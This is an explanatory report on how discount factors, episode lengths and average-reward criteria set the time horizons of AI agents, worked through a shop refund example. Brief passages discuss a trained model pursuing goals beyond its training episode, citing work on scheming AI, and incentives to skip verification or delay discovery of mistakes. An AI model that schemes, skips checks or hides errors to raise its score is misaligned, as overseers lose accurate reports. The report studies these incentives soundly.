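# Time horizons in the incentives of AI agents: rewarding lasting results over short-term gains

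## What is a time horizon in an agent's incentives?

The time horizon of an agent's incentives is how far into the future results count towards the agent's score. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, where each action can affect what it can do next. Examples include a chess program and a language model that answers a shop's complaints and can issue payments. If only today's results count, the agent has no incentive to take a loss today for a larger gain next month. If results count for years, taking the loss can raise its score, and so can other long-term conduct that its owners might not welcome. An agent's builders set its horizon when they choose how to score it, sometimes for mathematical convenience that has little to do with the results they want.

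### Reward, return and discount

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. At each step, the agent observes its situation and picks an action using a rule called its *policy*, which is usually learned. The agent then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step, and training adjusts the policy to increase rewards.

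The reward at a single step can be a poor guide. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the case of a drone that serves as a flying base station for a wireless network. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns the most right now, but the battery is low, and a drone that stays may lose power and fail its mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now and perhaps more in total. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the total of all rewards from the present step onward, in which later rewards usually weigh less:

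$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

$G_t$ is the return from step $t$, and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by gamma. With a gamma of 0.9, a reward has a weight of 1 if it comes at once, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and about 0.35 if ten steps later. With a gamma of 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic. With a gamma of 1, every reward has the same weight, however late it comes.

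The discount is partly there to keep total reward finite. Without it, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and two policies with infinite totals can't be ranked. The discount can also represent the risk that the interaction will end. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that this happens at the next step, so a gamma of 0.99 would suit a shop whose customers each have a 1% chance per day of moving away. But practitioners often discount even in tasks that end by themselves, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, and there the total would be finite anyway. The discount still favours early rewards in those tasks, whether or not the designer intended it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this effect "discounting bias" and lists its absence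 among the advantages of using a fixed end date with no discount.

An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training or evaluation adds up the rewards. A chess game has a natural end, but traffic control and running a shop do not, so the designer has to sum rewards indefinitely with a discount on later ones, score the average reward per step, or set a cutoff.

### The refund

Suppose a shop puts an agent in charge of complaints, and a customer asks for 20 dollars back. If the agent pays, the shop is 20 dollars poorer today and keeps the customer, who brings in 1 dollar of profit on every following day. If the agent refuses, the shop keeps the 20 dollars and loses the customer for good. Let one step be one day and let the reward be the shop's profit in dollars. The agent then chooses between two streams of rewards:

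- pay: −20, 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- refuse: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …

Refusing has a return of 0, and paying has a return of $-20 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots$. Which is higher depends on gamma and on whether rewards stop counting after some point.

### Four different horizons

People use "horizon" for at least four lengths of time that are relevant to this choice, and they can differ enormously for the same agent.

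When gamma is between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less and less but never for zero, so any cut-off is a convention. The usual one is the *effective horizon* of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 10 steps for a gamma of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. The rule comes from a geometric series. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that a constant reward $R$ at every step, forever, has a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. Without discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps of the same reward would give the same total.

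It really is only a rule of thumb. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives an exact definition, in which the designer first chooses a tolerance $\eta$ and then looks for the smallest number of steps $H$ after which the remaining share of the total weight is no more than $\eta$:

$$H(\eta) = \min\Big\{H : (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=H}^{\infty}\gamma^k \le \eta\Big\}$$

The expression on the left of the inequality simplifies to $\gamma^H$. For a gamma of 0.99 and 100 steps, it is about 0.37, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon. A designer who wants to leave out at most 5 percent has to count 299 steps. The horizon's length in time also depends on how long a step lasts. With a gamma of 0.99, the shop agent's effective horizon is 100 days if a step is a day, and an hour and forty minutes if a step is a minute.

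The **length of a training episode** also limits the time horizon, because nothing that happens after the episode ends adds to the return, whatever gamma is. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes this point formally for language models. When developers fine-tune a model on people's preferences between answers, the episode traditionally consists of one prompt and one response, a horizon of a single step. Agents get longer episodes, with many actions and observations, but often still only one reward. In *EPO* (2025), language-model agents learn household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations, with a gamma of 1 and a reward of 1 or 0 on the final turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise uses a single reward when the interaction ends. Even with a gamma of 1, an agent is not infinitely patient, because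 the end of the episode cuts off later rewards. A shop agent whose episode closes with the complaint would never receive a reward for the customer's later purchases.

The episode limits the pressure that training applies, but not necessarily the goals that the trained model pursues. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an "incentivized episode" as the span beyond which training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, that span could be at most six months, because no update to the model could have depended on anything later, and it may be much shorter. Training might still produce a model with a goal that extends beyond the episode, for instance because that goal earned more reward than a short-range one. This argument only shows what could happen, but it means that we can't infer that a model is short-sighted just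 because its episode was short.

A time horizon can mean **how far ahead the agent can plan competently**. A weak chess program that searches only a few moves deep may grab a pawn and walk into checkmate, even though it was rewarded only for winning. Searching deeper helps in chess, where the program knows the rules exactly, but many agents plan with a learned model of their surroundings, and the model's errors compound with every step. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning depth of an already trained control system on four simulated tasks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the system's normal setting, and planning took at least three times as much computation.

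For this reason researchers sometimes separate the discount factor that evaluates an agent from a smaller one that the agent uses when it plans. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), building on work by Jiang and colleagues from 2015, reports that intermediate planning discounts do best and that the best value rises as the agent's model becomes more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) finds the same pattern as the learner gets more data or better prior knowledge. An agent may thus plan over a short span precisely in order to do well over a long one, and a low gamma inside its planner is no evidence that its reward undervalues the future. (To add to the confusion, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for something else again, a quantity that bounds how much experience a learning algorithm needs in tasks without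 a discount.)

The best-known "time horizon" in AI measures competence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the length of task each model should complete half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. METR (2026) describes the figure as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so the figure does not measure patience, such as how the model would weigh 20 dollars today against a customer's profit next spring.

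One time horizon is **how long the people affected live with the result**. The customer who got no refund may have a broken heater all winter, long after the agent's episode has closed. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review evidence of a similar gap for chatbots. Developers train these systems largely on people's ratings of single responses, while the effects on skills, relationships and mood build up over months or years. In one of their examples, a year-long study of cancer specialists, early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual erosion of expertise. Ratings collected just after an answer can hardly capture that erosion. It is less clear how much of the harm comes from the ratings. Denton and colleagues do not treat training as the only cause, and they acknowledge that long-run outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours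 because many other things also influence users.

The term "temporal alignment" has no settled meaning. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) uses it for giving up-to-date answers, while *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats alignment over time as keeping behaviour consistent while preferences and incentives change. In this report, it means incentives that give later results the weight people want them to have. That weight can be small. For example, a shop that closes permanently on Saturday gains little from an agent that spends Friday building customer loyalty.

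### Three reasons to refuse

Suppose the shop agent refuses the refund. It looks short-sighted, but the refusal alone does not reveal why it happened, and the remedies differ.

The agent's reward may undervalue the future, perhaps because gamma is low or the episode ends with the complaint. Such an agent can predict that the customer will leave, but this doesn't change its decision because the lost profit carries almost no weight in its reward. Refusing is the correct choice under that reward, so a more capable model with the same reward would refuse more reliably.

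The reward may instead count profit from the customer for years, but the agent is bad at pursuing it. For example, the agent may wrongly expect the customer to come back regardless, or forget what it promised him last week. The refusal is then a mistake even when judged by the agent's own reward. Better forecasts or a better memory would fix this, but raising gamma would not, because giving a wrong forecast more weight doesn't correct it.

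The remaining possibility is that the score leaves out other people's losses. If the shop in the example is the only one in town, and the customer will keep buying there whether or not he gets his money back, then refusing the refund costs the shop nothing over any horizon. Even an agent with unlimited patience and perfect foresight would refuse. The customer still loses 20 dollars, and no discount factor can fix this because the rewards in the formula don't include his loss.

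Early recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video and social media platforms, optimised for clicks, views and likes. According to Denton and colleagues, researchers and platforms came to see that these signals often diverge from users' longer-term interests. They turned to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether users stayed and kept engaging. This lengthened the horizon, but the value measured was still largely value to the platform. Denton and colleagues argue that such measures often fail to address addiction and echo chambers, and can make them worse. Their term "alignment myopia" covers both feedback that comes too early and feedback that omits some of the people affected. Waiting longer to collect feedback would help only with the first problem.

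A tester can find the fault by changing one thing at a time. If the agent pays when given a correct forecast of what the customer will do and what he is worth, the problem was poor foresight. If it still refuses, the designer can lengthen the span over which rewards count, retrain it and see whether it now pays. If it doesn't, the designer can check whose losses the score includes. The causes can also combine. Language models are harder to test in practice because a deployed model has no gamma that the shop could look up or adjust. Whatever weight it gives to next month's profit came from its training as a whole, and an outside tester has to infer that weight from what the model does when the facts, the instructions or the stakes change.

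## How does a discount factor choose between quick and lasting gains?

In the refund example, paying costs the shop 20 dollars today and brings in 1 dollar of profit on every day that follows. Seen from today, those later dollars are worth $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots$, which adds up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Paying therefore has the higher return when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 20, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \gamma > \frac{20}{21} \approx 0.952.$$

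The agent refuses the refund at a gamma of 0.95, which makes the future profit from the customer worth 19 dollars, but pays it at 0.96, which makes that profit worth 24 dollars. Raising gamma from 0.96 to 0.99 increases the value to 99 dollars but doesn't change the decision. In general, the agent pays a refund of $c$ dollars if gamma is above $c/(c+p)$, where $p$ is the daily profit in dollars. With a daily profit of 1 dollar, a 5-dollar refund needs a gamma above 0.83 and a 100-dollar refund needs one above 0.99.

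These numbers all look close to 1, so it is easy to misjudge how heavily they discount later rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, mention an economic reading in which $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is an interest rate per step. At the refund threshold, that rate is 5 percent a day. A shop that borrows at 5 percent a year would need a daily gamma of about 0.99987 to match its borrowing rate. Even with a daily gamma of 0.99, a dollar received in a year counts for less than 3 cents.

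### Patience per step

Because gamma applies per step, changing the length of a step can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose the shop's engineers make the agent act every minute instead of once a day, but leave gamma at 0.99. Tomorrow's dollar is now 1,440 steps away and has a weight of $0.99^{1440}$, or about 0.0000005. The agent used to value the customer at 99 dollars, but now it would not spend one cent to keep him. The engineers can prevent this by setting the new gamma to the 1,440th root of the old one. The refund threshold of 0.952 per day then becomes about 0.999966 per minute.

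Steps of uneven length cause a similar problem. If the agent looks up the customer's order history in ten quick queries, it pushes every later reward ten steps further away. At 0.99 per step, this reduces the weight of those rewards by almost 10 percent, even if the queries take two seconds. With language models, a designer could treat each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a step. A reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would then have a weight of about 0.00004 at the first token. A gamma of 1, as in *EPO*, avoids the problem.

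### Pressure for speed

A discount also rewards finishing early. Suppose an agent can do a job perfectly in 100 steps, for a reward of 1, or in 50 steps at a quality of 0.7, for a reward of 0.7. With a gamma of 0.99, the quick job is worth $0.7 \times 0.99^{50}$, about 0.42, and the perfect one is worth $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. The quick job would be worth more at any quality above 0.61, because the 50 extra steps reduce the perfect job's value by 39 percent. At a quality of 0.7, the perfect job is worth more only when gamma is above about 0.993.

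Discounting can also discourage an agent from checking its work. Suppose a ten-step test raises the chance of a correct result from 90 to 95 percent. With a gamma of 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.86 with the test and 0.90 without it, so the agent does better to skip it. With a gamma of 0.999, the test is worth running. For losses, discounting instead rewards delay. With a gamma of 0.99, an agent that will lose 1 point when a mistake is discovered can cut the discounted loss to 0.37 by delaying discovery for 100 steps.

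Designers who want speed can also reward it directly by subtracting a fixed penalty for every step. For the two jobs above, the quick one wins if the penalty is more than 0.006 per step, since the perfect job gains 0.3 in quality but takes 50 more steps. A length penalty for a language model similarly subtracts points for every token, or for every token past some limit. Explicit penalties are easier to interpret than a discount because the designer can state in points how much each step matters. But they can make a return negative, which a discount on positive rewards never does. For a 100-step job with an 80 percent chance of success, a penalty of 0.01 per step makes the expected score for trying −0.2, so the agent does better to give up at once. With a gamma of 0.99 and no step penalty, the expected score is 0.29.

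A low discount factor is only one possible reason an agent rushes. In *EPO*, a success after thirty turns counted as much as one after five. If an agent trained this way hurries, the discount can't be the reason, and a tester would have to look for a limit on turns, a length penalty or habits from earlier training.

### The printer and the mail

In the refund example, the agent makes a poor choice once. When a choice keeps coming back, a low gamma can cost the agent a share of its reward forever. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, works through a case adapted from the computer scientist Sridhar Mahadevan. An agent repeatedly chooses between two round trips. The printer loop takes 5 steps and earns 5 points at the end, an average of 1 point per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and earns 20 points at the end, an average of 2. (The paper's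 text gives the larger reward as 10, but its averages and its threshold both require 20.) An agent that sticks with one loop forever has a return of

$$\frac{5\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5} \ \text{ for the printer} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}} \ \text{ for the mail.}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $4\gamma^5/(1+\gamma^5)$, which is greater than 1 only if $\gamma^5 > 1/3$, or $\gamma > 0.803$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the printer loop is worth slightly more, 3.05 against 3.01. The agent therefore repeats it forever and collects half the points it could have had, although its choice is correct by its own measure. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run such a policy forever when its only fault is a badly chosen criterion.

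Raising gamma doesn't always move an agent from quick gains towards lasting ones, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. One action in their example earns 1 point immediately. Another earns nothing at first, gains 6 points one step later and loses 8 points the step after that, so its value is $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$. The immediate point is better when gamma is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the delayed gain is better, because the agent gives enough weight to the 6 points but not yet to the loss that follows. Above 0.5 the immediate point is better again. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best choice between two policies can switch back and forth any number of times as gamma rises. The refund has a single threshold because its whole cost comes before its gains. When gains and losses alternate, a designer who tests an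 agent at two values of gamma can't assume that its behaviour in between is a compromise.

### Why designers still discount

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, but other methods, such as averaging, can also give finite numbers. Most of the other reasons for discounting concern learning, and only a few concern what the designer wants the agent to achieve.

The best reason for discounting that comes from the task itself is that the task may really end. If a customer has a 1 percent chance per day of moving away, the expected profit from him without discounting is 99 dollars, the same as a gamma of 0.99 gives. But Dewanto and Gallagher note that a fixed discount may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the situation or on the agent's actions. In a shop it surely does, since customers who have just lost an argument over a refund leave more often than others. The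 designer would have to model that difference separately, because one fixed gamma applies to every customer.

Discounting also makes learning faster and less noisy. Many algorithms estimate each state's value, the return that the agent can expect from there, and repeatedly correct it using the estimates for the states that follow. In the basic version, each round multiplies the largest error by gamma or less. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds with a gamma of 0.9, and about 230 with 0.99. Without a discount, this guarantee doesn't hold. With a high gamma, the score for one refund decision also includes months of sales that had nothing to do with it, so the decision's own effect is hard to pick out. A lower gamma removes much of that noise but introduces a bias, because it also removes real later effects.

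Schneckenreither describes another difficulty with high gammas in businesses, where rewards arrive at nearly every step. Every state's value includes the average reward multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. In one of his examples, an agent can repeatedly earn either 2 points and then 0, or 0 points and then 2. With a gamma of 0.99, the better action has a value of 100.502 and the worse one 100.482. An agent whose estimates of these values are off by even 1 percent can't tell which action is better.

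An inaccurate model is another reason to plan with a low gamma. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. For each problem, they estimated a model from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour and computed the best policy for that model at different planning gammas. They scored each policy in the real problem with a gamma of 0.99. As in *POMRL*, the best planning gamma rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs it stayed well below 0.99 on average.

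Jiang and colleagues' explanation is overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. When gamma is 0, only one policy can be best (barring ties), however the states lead to one another. As gamma rises, more policies could be best under some pattern of transitions. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 policies could be best once gamma is high enough. A planner with little data can then easily choose a policy that looks better only because of errors in the model. In their experiments, no fixed planning gamma was best for every amount of data. Choosing gamma by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate on data held back from the model, came close to the best fixed value throughout.

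The result comes from tiny problems, although Jiang and colleagues also found it in a larger benchmark, where the best search depth increased with the number of simulated runs. The result also depends on the model being wrong. With an accurate model, a short planning horizon mainly saves computation, at the risk of worse plans. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much worse those plans can be.

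A low gamma that helped the planner becomes a problem when it is also used to measure success. Some designers deliberately set the agent's own gamma low, or even to 0, to keep it from pursuing long plans. Schneckenreither reports that almost all studies used a value very close to 1, such as 0.99. That value is still arbitrary unless someone has checked it against how long an action's effects last in the task.

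### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

One alternative drops gamma altogether and scores a policy by its *average reward* per step over an infinite run:

$$\bar{r}(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The mail loop averages 2 and the printer loop averages 1, so the mail loop ranks higher, with no risk of choosing the wrong gamma. In the refund example, paying averages 1 dollar a day and refusing averages 0.

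Average reward doesn't remove the pressure for speed. If there is an endless queue of jobs, the agent that works at a quality of 0.7 earns 0.7 points every 50 steps, or 0.014 per step. The perfectionist, which takes 100 steps per job, earns 0.010 per step. Speed is valuable here because finishing a job sooner lets the agent start the next one sooner. If there were only one job and nothing to do afterwards, the agent would lose nothing by taking the extra 50 steps, but a gamma of 0.99 would still penalise them.

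*Blackwell optimality*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, requires a policy to be best for every gamma between some threshold and 1, rather than for one chosen value. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, and it always has the highest possible average reward. But not every policy with the highest average reward is Blackwell-optimal. In Schneckenreither's example, earning 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on has the same average as 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, but only the first is Blackwell-optimal, because its points come earlier.

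This suggests choosing a gamma above the critical value and using an ordinary discounted algorithm. The critical value is 20/21 for the refund and 0.803 for the two loops, but in general nobody knows it in advance, because it depends on how long actions take to have consequences in the task. Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small navigation task and found a critical value of about 0.83. Gammas near that value worked best, because higher ones slowed learning and lower ones led to worse policies. But their other experiments showed that the critical value can change with the number of states or a constant in the rewards, even among tasks of the same family.

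Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the critical value from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. The bound holds for every finite problem whose rewards and probabilities are fractions, but it is extremely conservative. For the refund example, which has three states (complaint, customer kept, customer lost), it requires a gamma within about $10^{-23}$ of 1, or an effective horizon of about $10^{23}$ days. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round that gamma to exactly 1. The guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest until someone finds tighter bounds, which Grand-Clément and Petrik name as an important direction for future work.

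### Is discounting the wrong objective?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They argue that in continuing tasks, which have no natural end, the usual discounted problem does not define a best policy at all for agents that use *function approximation*. Such an agent stores its policy in a compact form, such as a neural network, that can't represent every possible policy.

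A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. An agent that can store a separate action for each state can always represent such a policy. A compact policy may have to treat some states alike, in which case raising the return from one state can lower it from another.

Suppose the shop agent has to apply one rule to all complaints. Half of the customers bring in 1 dollar a day if they stay, and the others bring in 10 cents. With a gamma of 0.99 and a refund of 20 dollars, paying the refund gains 79 dollars on each customer in the first group and loses about 10 dollars on each customer in the second. "Always pay" is better in one state and "always refuse" is better in the other, so neither policy is optimal by the definition. The designer has to weight the states to choose a policy. With equal weights, paying is better.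 Refusing would be better if fewer than about 11 percent of the complaints came from the first group.

The objection turns on where those weights should come from. The designer could weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Naik and colleagues reject this for continuing tasks because an agent that runs for years may never see its starting state again, so its first weeks deserve no special importance. The alternative is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. But then gamma drops out:

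$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{s} d_\pi(s)\, v_\gamma^\pi(s) = \bar{r}(\pi)$$

In this formula, $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $v_\gamma^\pi(s)$ is its discounted return from there. At a random step in a long run, the agent's expected reward is $\bar{r}(\pi)$, and it is the same at every later step. The expected discounted sum is therefore $\bar{r}(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest discounted sum for any $\gamma$. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise average reward explicitly.

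Gamma can still cause problems in practice. Common algorithms choose whichever action has the highest discounted value in the current state, and they never optimise the weighted average in the formula. Changing gamma can therefore change the policy they produce, as with the two loops. Raising gamma towards 1 would fix this in theory, but most of these algorithms become increasingly unstable as gamma rises.

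The argument works against the definition that demands the best return from every state, but it does not show that a discounted objective is impossible to write down. Dewanto and Gallagher give one such objective, the expected discounted return from a randomly drawn starting state, which a large family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods is meant to maximise. It assigns each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared, with or without a neural network. Naik and colleagues also considered this objective and objected that it measures the wrong thing, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests.

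Whether discounted reward from the starting states is the wrong measure depends on the work. The objection is convincing for an agent that controls the temperature of a data centre, because it starts once and then runs for years. A shop agent that handles thousands of separate complaints starts afresh with each one, so the starting states are the cases the shop cares about. Language-model agents that train on separate tasks are in a similar position, and the plain sum of rewards over an episode is already a well-defined objective for them. Naik and colleagues would reply that very long episodes are effectively continuing tasks. That seems right for an agent that keeps its memory and commitments from one task to the next, but less so for one that forgets everything in between.

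Average reward also has drawbacks. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that, in general, a small change in a policy can make its average reward change abruptly, which is a problem for methods that learn by small improvements. Experimental results are mixed and come from small test problems. Mahadevan, in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, compared an average-reward method called R-learning with Q-learning, the best-studied discounted method, in a grid world and a simulated robot task. R-learning could beat Q-learning in both after fine-tuning, but it was quite sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck in inferior cycles. Schneckenreither combined the two approaches by learning the average separately and discounting only the remainder. His method found the best policy on all three of his test problems, while standard discounting did not.

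### One-off losses

Average reward can also make an agent too patient because, as Grand-Clément and Petrik put it, the average "ignores any return gathered in finite time". If the refund rose from 20 dollars to a million and the customer then brought in 1 dollar a day forever, paying would still average 1 dollar a day and refusing would average 0. The agent would therefore pay, even though the shop would need about 2,740 years to get its money back.

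A Blackwell-optimal agent would still pay the million, because paying gives the higher discounted return for every gamma above 1,000,000/1,000,001. Blackwell optimality can, however, distinguish between policies with equal average rewards. If a 5-dollar voucher would keep the customer just as well as the million, the average-reward criterion ranks the two equally, but a Blackwell-optimal agent chooses the voucher.

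The average is also useless for a different reason when customers eventually leave, as real ones do. If the customer will certainly be gone in ten years, paying the refund and refusing it both have an average of 0, so the criterion gives no reason to spend even one cent on keeping him. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same problem for any task that ends, since an infinite run of zeros follows whatever the agent did. They solve it by treating the task as one that starts again each time it ends. In the shop, a new complaint would follow each old one, refunds would become a regular expense, and the average would count them properly.

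Average reward only accounts for gains and losses that recur. Suppose an agent can permanently save 1 cent a day by switching off the warehouse sprinklers, and this leads to a single fire, after which the shop rebuilds and carries on as before. The average reward still rises by 1 cent a day, because a one-time loss averages out to zero over an unlimited future.

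## Will the agent keep to its own long-term plan?

An agent can give next month's profit plenty of weight today and still never earn it, because it drops the plan once it has to make the sacrifice the plan requires. *Time consistency* means the agent still prefers today's plan when the time comes to carry it out, if nothing unexpected has happened. It depends on the shape of the discount curve, and even a very patient agent can lack it.

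With a fixed gamma, a reward's weight shrinks by the same proportion for every step of delay, which makes the curve exponential. The choices of people and animals often fit a *hyperbolic* curve better. On that curve, a reward $t$ days away has a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls. Suppose $k$ is 1 and a supplier owes the shop a rebate. The agent can collect 10 dollars on day 10 or 15 dollars on day 11.

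| Day of the decision | Value of 10 dollars on day 10 | Value of 15 dollars on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Day 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 15 dollars, but on day 10 it takes the 10, even though the amounts and dates haven't changed and it has learned nothing new. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, explain such reversals by how much one more day of delay reduces a reward's weight. On this curve, moving a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, but moving it from day 9 to day 10 reduces its weight by only one eleventh. An extra 5 dollars makes up for the smaller reduction but not the larger one.

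An exponential curve can't produce a reversal. On any day $k$ up to day 10, the value of the 15 dollars divided by the value of the 10 dollars is

$$\frac{15\,\gamma^{11-k}}{10\,\gamma^{10-k}} = 1.5\,\gamma,$$

and $k$ has dropped out. An agent with a gamma above 2/3 prefers to wait on every day, and an agent with a lower gamma never plans to wait in the first place. Its plan may be a poor one, but it sticks to it.

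People do seem to reverse. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite a 1994 experiment for the finding that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow. (Researchers have also fitted hyperbolic curves to language models' answers.)

### Which curves keep a plan stable?

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz traced the problem to the discount curve and proved that only an exponential curve avoids it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) repeats the claim. Lattimore and Hutter describe many other consistent ways to discount, which is compatible with Strotz's result because they let the weights depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay.

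Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent gives, at age $k$, to a reward at time $t$. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every age $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

In words, the agent must keep the weights it had at the start, apart from a common factor. That factor doesn't affect its choices because it multiplies the value of every option equally. But if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes as the agent ages, there is some choice, such as the rebate, that the agent would make one way when young and the other way when old.

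Strotz's result covers weights that depend only on the delay, so that the curve restarts every day. The condition then requires each extra day of delay to shrink a weight by the same proportion, and only an exponential curve does that. If the agent instead counts from a fixed date, a curve of any shape meets the condition. On day 10, a hyperbolic agent that started counting on day 0 still gives the two payments weights of 1/11 and 1/12, so it waits for the 15 dollars.

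"Profit over the next 30 days" is an inconsistent target because the 30-day window moves forward every day, whereas "profit until 31 December" has a fixed end date. An agent can even grow more patient with age without breaking its plans. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that gave a reward at time $t$ a weight of $t^{-1.01}$, counted from the agent's start. The agent took small immediate rewards for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to a large delayed one. They detected no action that contradicted its plan from the step before.

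Whether the curve should restart depends on what it represents. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on an argument by Peter Sozou that treats a hyperbolic curve as a belief about risk. Suppose the supplier could go bankrupt at any time, and the agent knows that the risk is constant but not how large it is. With a suitable prior belief, the chance that the rebate is still available after $t$ days is exactly $1/(1+t)$. But ten days without a bankruptcy are evidence that the risk is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) therefore divides each later survival probability by the probability of having survived so far. On day 10, the chance that the supplier lasts one more day is 11/12, so 15 dollars tomorrow are worth 13.75 and the agent waits. An agent that goes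 back to a weight of 1/2 ignores the evidence from those ten days. Uncertainty about a risk can thus justify the hyperbolic curve but not the reversal, unless the agent faces a new and unknown risk each time.

### Always one more day

A reversal on the rebate costs 5 dollars once. If the agent can postpone a decision again and again, inconsistency can cost it everything. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can accept a single offer that grows with time. It is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one and ignores everything later. At step 1 it plans to accept 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it plans to accept 3/4 at step 3. It goes on like this forever and receives nothing. An exponential agent with a gamma of 0.9 accepts the third offer. (An agent with consistent weights can also wait forever, if it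 doesn't discount and there is no last date.)

A chess program that always searches a fixed number of moves ahead has the same kind of moving window. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in chess, presumably because few games contain offers that keep growing. They also prove that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is small if the weights are close to consistent ones. Rounding errors in gamma and cutting off an exponential curve far enough ahead therefore do little harm.

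Lamont and colleagues produced the same procrastination in a simulation. At every step, their agent could take 4 points at once or follow a six-step route that gave no points until the end, when it gave 1,000. Always taking the route earned 33,000 points over 200 steps. They tried eleven hyperbolic curves of different steepness. With one of them, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points now and start the route at the next step. It never started, and it finished with 792 points. With the other ten, it followed its plans, because an inconsistent curve only causes this problem when the available rewards fall in the range where their ranking flips. The run is better evidence that this pattern can occur than of when it occurs, because under the formula in their paper, starting at once should have been worth about 100 points and starting one step later about 89.

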